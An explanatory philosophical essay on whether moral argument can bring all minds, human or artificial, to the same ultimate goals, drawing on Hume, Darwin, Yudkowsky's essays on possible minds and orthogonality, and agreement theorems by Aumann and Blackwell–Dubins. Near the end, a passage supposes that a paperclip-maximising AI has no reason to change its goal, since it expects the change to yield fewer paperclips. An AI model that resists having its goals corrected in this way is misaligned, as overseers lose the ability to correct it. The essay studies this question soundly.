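# Can Moral Argument Bring All Minds to the Same Ultimate Goals?

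## Terminal values, moral argument and what agreement could mean

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know. One of its older questions is whether reasoning alone could bring every thinking being to the same ultimate goals. Some philosophers have held that it could, just as everyone who follows a proof in geometry reaches the same theorem. David Hume denied this in the eighteenth century. People who think about advanced artificial intelligence have returned to the question because, if reasoning could do this, a clever enough machine might be able to work out good values for itself.

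### A dispute with two parts

Suppose that Anna supports the death penalty for murder and Ben opposes it. Both want fewer innocent people to die, but Anna believes that executions save innocent lives by deterring murderers, while Ben believes that they deter nobody. Research on murder rates could, in principle, settle this part of their disagreement. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, describes the general pattern, in which two people share a principle about which consequences to avoid and differ only over whether an action will have them. Such people may have no moral disagreement at all.

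Suppose the research is finished and Anna and Ben accept all of it. Anna may still think a murderer deserves to die, whatever the effect on anybody else, and Ben may still think the state should never kill a prisoner. Further crime figures are irrelevant to this disagreement. But one of them might be biased, or might not have thought about the matter enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reserves the word "radical" for disagreements that would remain if those faults were also removed, in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for.

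Philosophers disagree about how much actual moral disagreement is radical. Smyth reports that virtually every prominent moral realist who has written on the problem attributes much moral disagreement to differing beliefs about non-moral facts. He thinks this explanation almost always fails for the disagreements that matter most. One of his cases is an eighteenth-century public execution by torture, described by Michel Foucault, at which Smyth says people stood and cheered. It is hard to name a non-moral fact that the crowd had missed, since they could see that the man was in pain. The Stanford entry is more cautious and treats any confident estimate of how much disagreement is radical as premature until philosophers agree on what counts as a fault in moral thinking.

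### Terminal and instrumental values

A terminal value is something a mind values for its own sake. Philosophers also call it an ultimate or final goal. An instrumental value is something a mind values only because it helps bring about something else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with a man whose sister has pneumonia. The man wants to give her penicillin, and he wants her to live. English uses the same verb for both, but he wants the penicillin only for what it will do. Yudkowsky turns this into a small calculation. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers: here 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. The man believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without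 it. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability given that action, and then added up:

- Give penicillin: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9
- Withhold penicillin: (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

So he gives her the penicillin. Suppose somebody then convinces him that penicillin causes pneumonia, and his two sets of probabilities swap. The expected utilities swap too, and he will now fight to keep the drug away from her. An argument about facts has reversed an instrumental value, but his utility function, and with it his terminal value, is unchanged. This is partly because the model has no step at which evidence changes the utility function. Whether real minds have such a step is a separate question.

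Real minds are less tidy. A terminal value need not override everything else. Yudkowsky values his sister's life for its own sake, but he would let her die if saving her meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth. People can also value something for itself and as a means to something else. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Intrinsic values* gives the example of someone who wants a dog both for its own sake and for companionship. People have no list of their own terminal values, and Yudkowsky compares the search for them to archaeology, with plenty of room for error. *Terminal Value*, the Alignment Forum's reference page for AI safety researchers, adds that nobody knows how well the concept fits living creatures.

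This untidiness makes evidence hard to interpret. When an argument seems to have changed what someone ultimately cares about, it is usually also possible that the old value was instrumental all along and the person had not noticed.

### How moral arguments usually work

Most everyday moral arguments tie a new conclusion to something the listener already cares about, rather than trying to supply a new terminal value. Yudkowsky's example is gun control. One side claims that a ban would reduce crime, the other that it would increase crime, and both assume that crime is bad because they value human lives and happiness. The opponent of the ban may also value freedom, perhaps for its own sake, and crime statistics will not settle that part of the dispute.

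A campaigner against battery cages who shows people a film of the hens is doing the same kind of thing. The film works on viewers who already dislike animal suffering. Yudkowsky offers female circumcision as a contrasting case, a dispute he does not think is really about how best to achieve a shared value of treating women fairly. He may be dismissing that possibility too quickly, since some defenders of the practice hold beliefs about health and marriage that evidence could change. Even so, the fact that people often change each other's minds about right and wrong is only weak evidence that argument can give anyone a new ultimate goal.

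### Hume on "ought" and on ends

Hume made two claims that explain why the second part of Anna and Ben's dispute is so hard to settle. The first is about logic. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he complained that moral writers reason about God or human affairs in sentences that use "is", then pass without notice to sentences that use "ought". He wrote that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that the writer should explain how it can follow from statements that are entirely different from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that scholars argue heatedly over what Hume meant by his main moral theses, but they usually read this passage to mean that no "ought" follows from "is" alone. Anna faces this difficulty because "executions reduce murders" does not entail "the state ought to execute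 murderers". She needs another premise, perhaps that the state ought to do whatever reduces murders, and a listener who rejects that premise can accept all her facts and still reject her conclusion without contradicting himself.

Hume's other claim is about motives. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and he wants that because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no answer, and Hume thinks it absurd to demand one. If every desire needed a further reason, the chain of reasons would never end. Something must therefore be desirable for its own sake, and feeling, rather than reason, determines what that is.

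In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier part of the *Treatise*, Hume says a desire can be unreasonable in only two ways: it may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead a person to choose means that will not work. Otherwise, no desire is contrary to reason, even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger. Hume makes the same point in the *Enquiry* by comparing two killers. Oedipus did not know that Laius was his father, so better information might have saved Laius. Nero knew exactly what he was doing when he had his mother Agrippina killed, so there was no ignorance to correct.

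Hume's argument depends on a narrow idea of reason. He defines reason as the discovery of truth and falsehood, and since a desire is neither true nor false, it cannot be contrary to reason. Philosophers who think reason does more than this will reject his first premise. Hume also concedes that reason can excite a new passion by informing someone that a fitting object for it exists. An argument can therefore lead a listener to want something he did not want before, though on Hume's account he was already disposed to want it.

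Hume argued that anyone who claims right and wrong bind every rational mind must meet two requirements. They must identify the relations in which right and wrong consist, and then show that these relations move the will of every well-disposed mind, however immense the other differences between minds. As he wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". He thought that nobody could meet either requirement. He also believed that no nation, and no single person in any nation, had ever lacked moral feeling completely. On this view, human beings agree about morals, to the extent that they do, because they share a mental constitution.

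### Darwin's bees

A creature with a different constitution might then have a different morality. Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to the human level. It would remember times when it had followed a passing impulse against a more lasting social instinct, and would feel something like remorse. But its conscience need not resemble ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

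The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely want a milder solution to the problem of population. His reply expresses the hope that better thinking brings different creatures closer together morally. Darwin answered in a note to his second edition that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by means such as killing infant girls, so he doubted that the bees would be any gentler. Neither man had much evidence. The bee passage is a thought experiment, and it shows at most that a creature with intelligence and a conscience would not obviously share human morality.

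### Persuading someone and giving them a good reason

An argument has persuasive force for a given mind if it can cause that mind to accept its conclusion. It has rational force if it gives the mind good reason to accept the conclusion, whether or not the mind does so. A flattering speech can win over a jury without offering a good reason, and a correct proof can leave a tired student unconvinced. Hume made a related point at the start of his discussion of morals, where he observed that difficult reasoning "may silence, without convincing an antagonist", and that even the conviction it does produce tends to fade once people leave the study.

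Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that the power to compel belongs to the minds that process arguments, not to the arguments themselves. This is nearly true by definition for persuasive force, since the same words convince one person and bore another. It is harder to establish for rational force, because many philosophers think that a good reason is good for everybody. An argument's failure to move a listener is direct evidence only about its persuasive force.

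### Who would have to agree

Convergence is the movement of different minds towards the same terminal values. A claim about convergence means little unless it is clear which minds it covers, and writers often shift between four groups.

- **All possible minds.** A possible mind is any physically realisable system that forms beliefs and acts on goals, whether or not it will ever exist. A single exception is enough for a no.
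- **All rational minds.** The answer here depends on what "rational" requires. If it requires only consistent beliefs and effective means, very strange minds may qualify. If it requires caring about the right things, everyone rational agrees by definition and nobody has learned anything. Smyth makes a similar complaint about realists who explain a disagreement by calling one side irrational, when "rational" turns out to mean holding the correct moral beliefs.
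- **Most minds likely to exist.** This is a forecast, and it depends on how evolution, upbringing and engineering produce minds. A bizarre mind that nobody will ever build counts for nothing here.
- **All humans.** The conditions matter a great deal. People as they are now plainly disagree, and Smyth argues that this is no evidence either way about what ideally rational people would think.

If all possible minds would agree, so would the members of every smaller group. But humans might all agree even if some other possible mind would not. Yudkowsky accepts that some sequence of arguments might convince every neurologically intact human, but says this would hardly be the same thing philosophically as convincing every possible mind.

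### Three views about moral truth and motivation

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If Ben's claim that executions are wrong is true in this sense, executions would still be wrong even if everyone, including Ben, came to approve of them.

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. Suppose Ben says it is right to oppose executions but feels no inclination to oppose them. An internalist concludes that he doesn't sincerely believe what he says, whereas an externalist thinks he might sincerely believe it.

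Reasons internalism is the view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. On this view, if nothing Anna cares about could lead her to oppose executions, she has no reason to oppose them.

Anyone can hold one of these views without the others, and realism alone does not imply which minds will respond to moral argument. Hume argued that moral judgements move people, that reason by itself does not, and that moral judgements are therefore not conclusions of reason. His first premise is close to motivational internalism. Externalists reject that premise, so they can grant that reason by itself moves nobody and still hold that reason discovers moral truths. On their view, minds could agree in their moral beliefs and still pursue different goals, as when a mind might accept that cruelty is wrong and go on being cruel.

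### Two claims about possible minds

The non-universality claim, as Yudkowsky states it in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, is that every argument, however convincing it seems to us, fails to persuade at least one possible mind. That mind may be different for each argument, and it may simply be indifferent rather than want something contrary.

The opposite-mind claim is stronger: for any mind that an argument leads to a terminal value, there is a possible mind that ends with the opposite value. The nearest wording comes from *Is Morality Given?* (2008), a dialogue by Yudkowsky in which a character named Subhan pairs every possible mind whose utility function assigns a terminal value of +1 with "an equal and opposite mind" that assigns −1. Yudkowsky warns at the top that neither speaker represents his own position. Subhan's sentence also matches minds by what they value, not by how they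 respond to argument. Subhan addresses responses to argument with an invented species, the Space Cannibals, who keep their promises scrupulously and kill for fun, and whom no fact or chain of reasoning would ever convince that murder is wrong.

Suppose an argument leads some mind to value kindness for its own sake. The non-universality claim is true if some possible mind hears the same argument and is not persuaded, while the opposite-mind claim is true only if some possible mind ends up valuing cruelty for its own sake. Both claims are about what is possible, and both differ from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

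## The argument from the range of possible minds

Yudkowsky argued for the non-universality claim in a run of short essays that he published online in June and July 2008. He had a practical target. Some people interested in AI expected any sufficiently advanced machine to discover the one true morality, and others hoped that a machine left entirely free would arrive at virtue by itself. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he lists his own younger self, "Eliezer1996", among the hopeful. His case against them runs roughly as follows:

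1. The range of possible minds is enormous, so any claim about what all of them do has an enormous number of chances to be false.
2. Each step in a mind's thinking is a physical event with physical causes. Wherever one machine responds to an argument by accepting it, engineers could build a similar machine that does not accept it.
3. No part of a mind stands apart from this machinery, ready to recognise a good argument and overrule everything else.
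4. So for every argument there is at least one possible mind that it fails to persuade. Whether an argument compels depends on the mind that receives it.

The first step makes the conclusion look likely, but the second and third do most of the work.

### Counting minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a map of possible minds. All human beings fit inside a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much in their design. The minds of improved humans lie around the dot, then whatever they might grow into, and then everything else, including AIs stranger than any of these. He suggests that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

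He then considers only the minds whose design would fit into a trillion bits (ones and zeros). He puts their number at two to the trillionth power, which has about 300 billion digits. Each of these minds is a chance for the claim "all minds do X" to be false and for the claim "at least one mind does X" to be true.

This is a useful warning because, as Yudkowsky says, people tend to predict what a strange mind would do by imagining themselves in its place. But the number of possible minds does not determine how likely a generalization about them is to be false. A commenter under *No Universally Compelling Arguments* asked readers to apply the same reasoning to the numbers from one to a trillion. "All of these numbers are positive" has a trillion chances to be false, but it is true because the set contains only positive numbers. Similarly, every mind in Yudkowsky's set has a design that fits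 into a trillion bits, because he defined the set that way.

He cannot get a probability from the number of minds alone. Suppose there are N minds and each has an independent chance q of rejecting some argument. The chance that all of them accept it is (1 − q)^N, which for an N this large is practically zero unless q is extremely small. But nobody knows q, and the minds' responses are not independent, because all minds share whatever features a system needs to be a mind. For some generalisations about minds, the chance of an exception is exactly zero. It is also unclear how many of the trillion-bit designs are minds. Another commenter pointed out that leading AI researchers once expected to find minds among systems built from symbolic logic, where he believed there were none.

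Yudkowsky says that the space of possible minds contains a mind with almost any "logically consistent property" that you care to imagine. This leaves open the more basic question of whether a mind could fully understand what is wrong with cruelty and remain indifferent to it. Some philosophers think that such a mind is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, so even a larger set of minds wouldn't contain one. We can't settle whether they are right by counting possible minds.

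### The transistor and the ghost

The second step shows how to build the exception. Suppose a mind runs on transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, and one of them outputs +3 volts when the mind agrees with an argument. Yudkowsky pictures a second machine that is almost the same, except for a trapdoor under that transistor. At the crucial moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the second machine does not agree. This breaks no law of physics, because the engineers put the grey man there. For an argument to persuade every mind, something would have to stop him, which Yudkowsky pictures as a little blue woman who appears from nowhere and strangles him.

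One commenter asked what the difference was, since engineers could also build the blue woman. A machine built with her would agree with the argument, but the argument would be universally persuasive only if every machine had her, including the ones whose engineers left her out.

Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they picture a program as instructions to somebody inside the computer, who can read them and decide whether they make sense. In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) he repeats a tutor's story about a student whose program printed a shopping total before calculating it. When the tutor pointed this out, the student replied that the computer should put the instructions in the right order, because the right solution was logical. But there was nobody inside the computer to notice what was logical. Likewise, if an AI examines its own values and rejects them, something in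 its design caused it to.

A machine can still reach conclusions that its makers never thought of. Deep Blue, the chess computer, played better moves than its programmers could have written into it, and every move followed from their code. A commenter under *No Universally Compelling Arguments* hoped that an AI could do something similar in ethics if it were given plenty of information about what people think is right and left to work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run to make that judgement, and where that code would come from. The commenter answered that other code might write it, in a process that led back to a human programmer by a route no human could follow. That seems possible, even without a ghost in the machine. But Deep Blue's programmers had built in what counts as winning a game. The commenter's machine would need an equivalent for ethics, and he did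 not say what it would be.

The grey man also looks like a cheat. Another commenter imagined a computer copy of himself, attached to a device that resets the copy whenever anybody asks whether the sky is blue. He would call the copy a mind and the device something outside it. On that view, the device resets the copy before it can finish considering the question, so the copy never rejects the answer. This distinction hardly matters to whether an argument can persuade every mind. The copy and the device together form beliefs, act on goals and fail to be persuaded, which is all that the non-universality claim requires. The distinction matters more to whether a mind could follow an argument to the end, without interference, and still reject the conclusion.

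### Four red balls and a white one

Yudkowsky's example of a barrel comes closer to that case. Two minds both follow Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each starts with a set of probabilities to revise, called its prior. Somebody draws five balls from the barrel, four red and one white, and each mind estimates how likely the next ball is to be red.

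The first mind starts out knowing nothing about the share of red balls, p, and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of drawing four reds and a white in a particular order is p⁴(1 − p). Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/30. The chance of the same five draws with another red after them is p⁵(1 − p), which averages 1/42. Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability that the next ball is red:

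(1/42) ÷ (1/30) = 30/42 = 5/7

This is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell (1989) gives the general form: if r of the first m draws are red, the probability that the next draw is red is (r + 1)/(m + 2).

The second mind gives red a 2/7 chance on the next draw. Yudkowsky does not say what prior it has, but one that works is certainty that the barrel started with 6 red balls and 6 white ones, and that nobody puts a ball back after drawing it. After the five draws, 2 red balls and 5 white ones would remain, so the chance of red would be 2/7. Each red ball drawn makes the first mind more confident that the next will be red, and the second mind less confident.

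The second mind differs because it was certain about the contents of the barrel before anyone drew a ball. Not putting balls back doesn't explain the difference. Zabell records that the English philosopher C. D. Broad repeated Laplace's analysis for that kind of drawing in 1918. A mind that begins with every possible number of red balls equally likely still arrives at 5/7. A third mind might be certain that somebody had chosen the colour of each ball by tossing a fair coin. It would answer 1/2 now and would still answer 1/2 after a thousand reds in a row.

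None of these minds has made an arithmetic mistake, and no grey man has interfered with them. But the example depends on one mind being certain that the urn began with 6 red balls and 6 white. That mind has no other theory to fall back on, so if it saw a seventh red ball, applying Bayes's rule would mean dividing by zero. In a discussion under *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, a post about puzzles of this kind, a reasoner instead starts with three theories of how the balls got into an urn and gives each a probability of 1/3. One theory says that the urn began with 5 red balls and 5 white, and the reasoner drops it as soon as a sixth red ball appears.

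Yudkowsky argues that removing all the assumptions from a mind would leave a rock, not a perfectly impartial philosopher. Without some prior, a reasoner who has seen five coloured balls has no reason to expect anything about the sixth.

### Why premises are not enough

A mind needs more than a prior, and Yudkowsky makes this point in *Created Already In Motion* (2008) with the help of Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, who was also a mathematician. In Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements about a triangle:

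- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles expects the Tortoise to accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other, but the Tortoise does not. So Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise happily accepts C and still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. This can go on for ever, because the Tortoise accepts each new statement Achilles gives him but never draws a conclusion from them.

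The Tortoise lacks the habit of adding Z to his beliefs once he believes both A and "if A then Z". Yudkowsky calls this habit a dynamic, meaning something that happens in a mind rather than something stored in it. Giving the Tortoise another belief is not enough to supply the missing dynamic. A mind must therefore have some dynamics before any argument can affect it, which is why Yudkowsky says that a mind must be "created already in motion".

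He then extends the point from belief to action, using the invented word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the child off is fuzzle, and also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. Because it has the dynamic that the Tortoise lacked, it concludes that pulling the child off is fuzzle. But it won't do so unless it also has a dynamic that turns "X is fuzzle" into doing X. Teaching it that acting on fuzzle beliefs is itself fuzzle won't help. Nor will proving to it that minds which act on such beliefs are more fuzzle than minds that don't, unless it already tends to rewrite itself in whatever way it believes is more fuzzle.

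The Tortoise half of this seems right, and it applies to every mind that reasons. The fuzzle half is more controversial, because Yudkowsky assumes that a mind can hold the belief without any tendency to act on it. If "fuzzle" means "morally right", a motivational internalist will deny that the bystander sincerely believes that saving the child is fuzzle. The internalist still has to admit that nobody can talk this bystander into moving, but will say that the bystander has failed to form a moral belief at all. One commenter also objected that having to start somewhere does not show that you have started in the right place. Achilles has no answer to the Tortoise, but that hardly shows that the Tortoise's way of thinking is as good as his.

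### The Space Cannibals and the opposite mind

So far the exceptions have mostly been minds that moral argument doesn't move. The opposite-mind claim comes from Subhan, the character in *Is Morality Given?* who does not speak for Yudkowsky. Subhan is arguing with Obert, who thinks that wanting to murder someone could never make the murder right.

Obert wonders why the society of the Space Cannibals, who kill for fun, wouldn't collapse. Subhan explains that their respect for promises holds it together, along with private assassination companies that sell revenge contracts. When the aliens execute somebody for running a red light, they auction the right to tear out the offender's throat. Subhan adds that nobody could even persuade them to want to change themselves to think murder is wrong.

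Obert says he isn't sure this is possible. Subhan accuses him of believing in a ghost in the machine, and here makes his remark about equal and opposite minds, with terminal values of +1 and −1.

Obert's doubt is reasonable. Subhan stipulates that the aliens are beyond persuasion, and a story about traffic offenders is no evidence that such aliens could exist. The support for that possibility comes from the point about physical machines. The Space Cannibals are also not the opposites of human beings, since they care about keeping promises, as most people do, and have institutions, laws and some idea of what people owe each other. They therefore illustrate the non-universality claim much better than they illustrate the sentence about +1 and −1.

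Consider again the argument that leads some mind to value kindness for its own sake. Subhan can use the transistor to describe a second mind that hears the argument and still cares only about stamps. But a voltage of −3 in the transistor means only that this mind has not agreed. It does not make the mind want cruelty.

The argument adds that engineers can choose a mind's utility function separately from the rest of its design. Let U be a utility function that gives 1 to helping a stranger, 0 to walking past him and −1 to hurting him. Multiplying every number by −1 gives −U, which ranks hurting him first and helping him last. An agent that pursues −U can use the same beliefs and planning methods as an agent that pursues U, since both look for the action with the highest score and only the scores differ. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference website about AI safety, supports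 this step with mathematical descriptions of agents that work with any utility function their designer chooses.

The opposite-mind claim only requires that some possible mind ends with the opposite value, so an agent that has −U from the start is enough. A stronger claim would be that some possible mind becomes cruel because it heard the argument for kindness. Such a mind would need a utility function that changes in response to arguments, and an added part that reverses the sign of whatever value the argument would otherwise have put there. If the original mind is possible, it is hard to see why a mind with this added part would be impossible.

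The argument has some limits. A real mind may have no utility function, in which case it is unclear what its opposite would be. Most people, for example, value loyalty in a vague and inconsistent way that nobody could reverse by changing a sign. Some designs also restrict which goals a mind can have. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical AI that can only care about its sensory input, such as a reward signal.

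Opposite goals may not be equally easy to pursue. One goal that Arbital describes as hopeless is to make a certain scrambled summary of the state of the whole universe come out as zero as often as possible. A mind that wanted the summary to come out as anything except zero would get what it wanted nearly all the time without doing anything. Subhan's word "equal" therefore claims too much, because even if a mind with the opposite values always exists, it may not be equally able to achieve its goals.

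### Would the same argument refute arithmetic?

If a grey man can stop a machine from agreeing that murder is wrong, he can also stop it from agreeing that 2 + 2 = 4. The Tortoise does not accept a theorem of geometry, and the mind that gives 2/7 does not accept an ordinary inference from experience. The argument would seem to prove too much if it undermined mathematics and science along with morality.

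One response is to accept the result but deny that it undermines anything. It is true that 2 + 2 = 4, even though no argument for it persuades every possible mind. Yudkowsky suggests this response in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He describes people who fear that "the sky is blue" would become a mere personal opinion if somebody could not, even in principle, be persuaded of it, and he concludes that objectivity cannot come from an argument that compels every physically possible mind. Anybody who accepts this cannot call morality arbitrary merely because some possible mind would reject every moral argument, unless they are willing to say the same about the colour of the sky.

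Another response is that nobody holds the view that the non-universality claim denies. A commenter under the essay asked who had ever doubted that irrational minds were possible, since we meet them every day. On this reading, a "universal" argument only has to persuade every sufficiently rational mind, and a machine with a grey man inside it is not sufficiently rational. Another commenter replied that few people would openly claim to have an argument that could convince anyone at all, but most present their arguments as though they did. Both commenters have a point, though the first defends the more interesting view.

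That view needs a test of rationality that doesn't assume the answer. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky complains about people who say that anything that doesn't think their way is by definition not a mind. A better test is whether a mind generally forms accurate beliefs and succeeds at what it tries to do. A mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 does badly on this test because, if it needs five bolts to hold up a shelf, it will buy two packets of two and the shelf will fall, one bolt short.

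An Arbital article considers whether a mind with very strange goals would also do badly, using the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips in existence. The article reviews the main arguments that such a mind is possible and examines whether each would work equally well for a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

If there are so many possible minds that one of them must want paperclips, then by the same reasoning one of them must also get its sums wrong. Somebody who finds paperclips a ridiculous goal can grant that a mind with that goal is possible, while expecting it to be weak, defective or very difficult to design. Arbital concedes that the number of possible minds alone supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the orthogonality thesis.

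The argument from Hume's separation of "is" from "ought" has two versions. One says that any judgement in a mind has causes, so different causes would have produced a different judgement. This is as true of arithmetic as it is of goals. The more specific version says that the physical world contains no ranking of outcomes from better to worse. Engineers can therefore change which outcomes a machine ranks highest without making its predictions less accurate. They can't do the same with its arithmetic, because it uses arithmetic to make the predictions. A moral realist might object that there are true rankings which the machine is getting wrong. But unless those truths help to predict something, getting them wrong won't make its predictions worse.

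The contrast is sharpest in practical matters. A paperclip maximiser does not value knowledge for its own sake, but it can see that physics and chemistry will help it make paperclips, so it has as much use for science as anyone else. A mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 has no comparable way to make up for its mistake, which will also damage its science.

A mind that examines itself can have a reason to revise a belief even if it currently thinks that any future self who disagreed would be wrong. If it thinks the sky is probably green, it can still see that a camera would give different readings under a green sky and a blue one, so it has a reason to look at the camera and update. The paperclip maximiser has no such reason to change its goal, because it expects that the change would lead to fewer paperclips whatever its sensors show.

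Finally, there are mathematical descriptions of agents that accept any utility function, but there is no equivalent in arithmetic. According to Arbital, there is no known simple and otherwise effective design that lets the engineer choose what 2 + 2 equals.

These comparisons are a good answer to the charge that the argument proves too much. We should expect minds that are good at forming accurate beliefs and getting what they want to agree on arithmetic, but we need a further argument to expect them to agree on goals. A philosopher can still call the paperclip maximiser irrational because its goal is unreasonable. Arbital correctly replies that this choice of words would not make the machine any less capable, but this leaves open whether the machine has a good reason to want something else.

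The weakest part of the comparison is the step from mathematical descriptions to real machines. Some of the descriptions are of agents larger than the environments they act in, and the more sophisticated ones need computing time that grows extremely fast. According to Arbital, there is no apparent reason why efficient versions should exist for some goals and not for others. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments to Arbital's 99% confidence in the orthogonality thesis. He thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful machine with limited computing power. If so, he considers human values much more likely to be ruled out than the goal of making paperclips.

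## Formal results on whether reasoning brings beliefs and goals together

Even if some possible minds will never be persuaded, minds that reason well and share what they know might still end up agreeing. Mathematicians have proved that, under strict conditions, such minds agree about facts. With some exceptions, these proofs do not apply to goals.

### When reasoners must agree about facts

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same prior and then receive different private information, the probabilities they now give to an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

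Suppose Anna and Ben treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Anna tosses it once in private and gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben gets tails on his private toss and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. Anna's private information divides them into groups, and she must give the event the same probability in every group, or her probability would not be common knowledge. Under the shared prior, her probability is therefore the event's probability across all these situations together. The same is true of Ben's probability, so the two are equal.

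Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree if those probabilities are not common knowledge. An example of Aumann's can be adapted to cards. Somebody draws a 1 from four cards numbered 1 to 4, and Anna and Ben are each asked how likely it is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Anna learns only that it is a 1 or a 2, so her answer is 1/2. Ben learns only that it is not a 4, so his answer is 1/3. If each knows what kind of information the other receives, Anna can work out Ben's answer, and Ben can work out hers, because it would also be 1/2 if she had learned that the card was a 3 or a 4. But their answers are not common knowledge, because for all Ben knows the card is a 3, and then Anna could not tell whether his answer was 1/3 or 1.

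They can fix this by talking. Once Ben announces 1/3, both know that everybody has ruled out the 4. If the card were a 3, Anna would now answer 0. When she repeats 1/2 instead, Ben can rule out the 3 as well, and his answer rises to 1/2.

The assumption of a shared prior is harder to satisfy. The minds that watched red and white balls come out of a barrel had different priors, so they could announce 5/7 and 2/7 to each other forever without agreeing. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admits that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He does not think this is conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of some systematic bias.

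### Different priors and the same evidence

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about people who have different priors but see the same evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben watch the same endless stream of data, which eventually settles every question they are considering, and Anna gives probability zero to every event that Ben gives probability zero. Then Anna must give probability 1 to her probabilities and Ben's converging. For Ben to give this probability 1 too, he must give probability zero to every event that Anna gives probability zero.

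QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, simulates the process with a sceptic who at first gives a coin a 0.11 chance of landing heads and an optimist who gives it 0.89. The coin's true chance of heads is 0.65. After 600 tosses their predictions for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. They still disagree more about the long run. The largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the whole future sequence has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers coins whose bias comes from the agents' own priors, and a different theorem guarantees agreement when the bias is fixed at 0.65.)

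The theorem fails if the two people disagree about what is possible. Suppose Ben is certain that a coin is fair, while Anna gives this a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over every possible bias. Any finite run of tosses is possible on both views, but Ben will always give heads a probability of 1/2. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* proves a general result that covers this case. Anna must give probability 0.3 to their opinions coming together and 0.7 to their ending up as far apart as two sets of opinions can be, which leaves no probability for anything in between.

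Nielsen and Stewart see no good reason to think that rationality requires people to agree in advance about what is possible. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as with endless sequences of coin tosses, every prior of the usual kind has to give probability zero to some of them, and two reasonable people may assign zero to different ones. Requiring agreement seems modest only when there are a few outcomes.

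Formal results also show that a small amount of shared evidence can move people's beliefs further apart. Suppose Anna gives a 0.9 chance to the claim that executions deter murderers, and Ben gives it 0.1. Somebody is about to toss an unrelated fair coin. Anna and Ben both give a probability of 0.5 to the statement "either the coin lands heads and executions deter, or it lands tails and they don't". When they see the coin land heads, Anna's probability for the statement rises to 0.9 and Ben's falls to 0.1, without either of them making a mistake.

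### Why the theorems do not reach goals

Both theorems are about probabilities, and utility functions do not appear in them. Imagine two agents who have the same belief about everything, so that neither theorem has any work left to do. One gives outcome X a utility of +1, the other gives it −1, and both give 0 to X not happening. They are considering an act that has a 0.5 chance of bringing about X:

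- The agent who wants X values the act at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- The agent who dreads X values it at 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5.

The gap between the two agents' valuations of the act is 1.0. New evidence raises the chance that the act will bring about X to 0.9. Both agents accept the evidence, and their valuations become 0.9 and −0.9, so the gap grows to 1.8. In general the gap is 2p, where p is the chance that the act brings about X. Evidence that lowered p to 0.1 would shrink the gap to 0.2, but only because the act would no longer make much difference to X, and the agents would still want what they wanted before. The size of the gap depends on how we compare one agent's utilities with the other's, but on any scale one agent will want the act done and the other will want to stop it.

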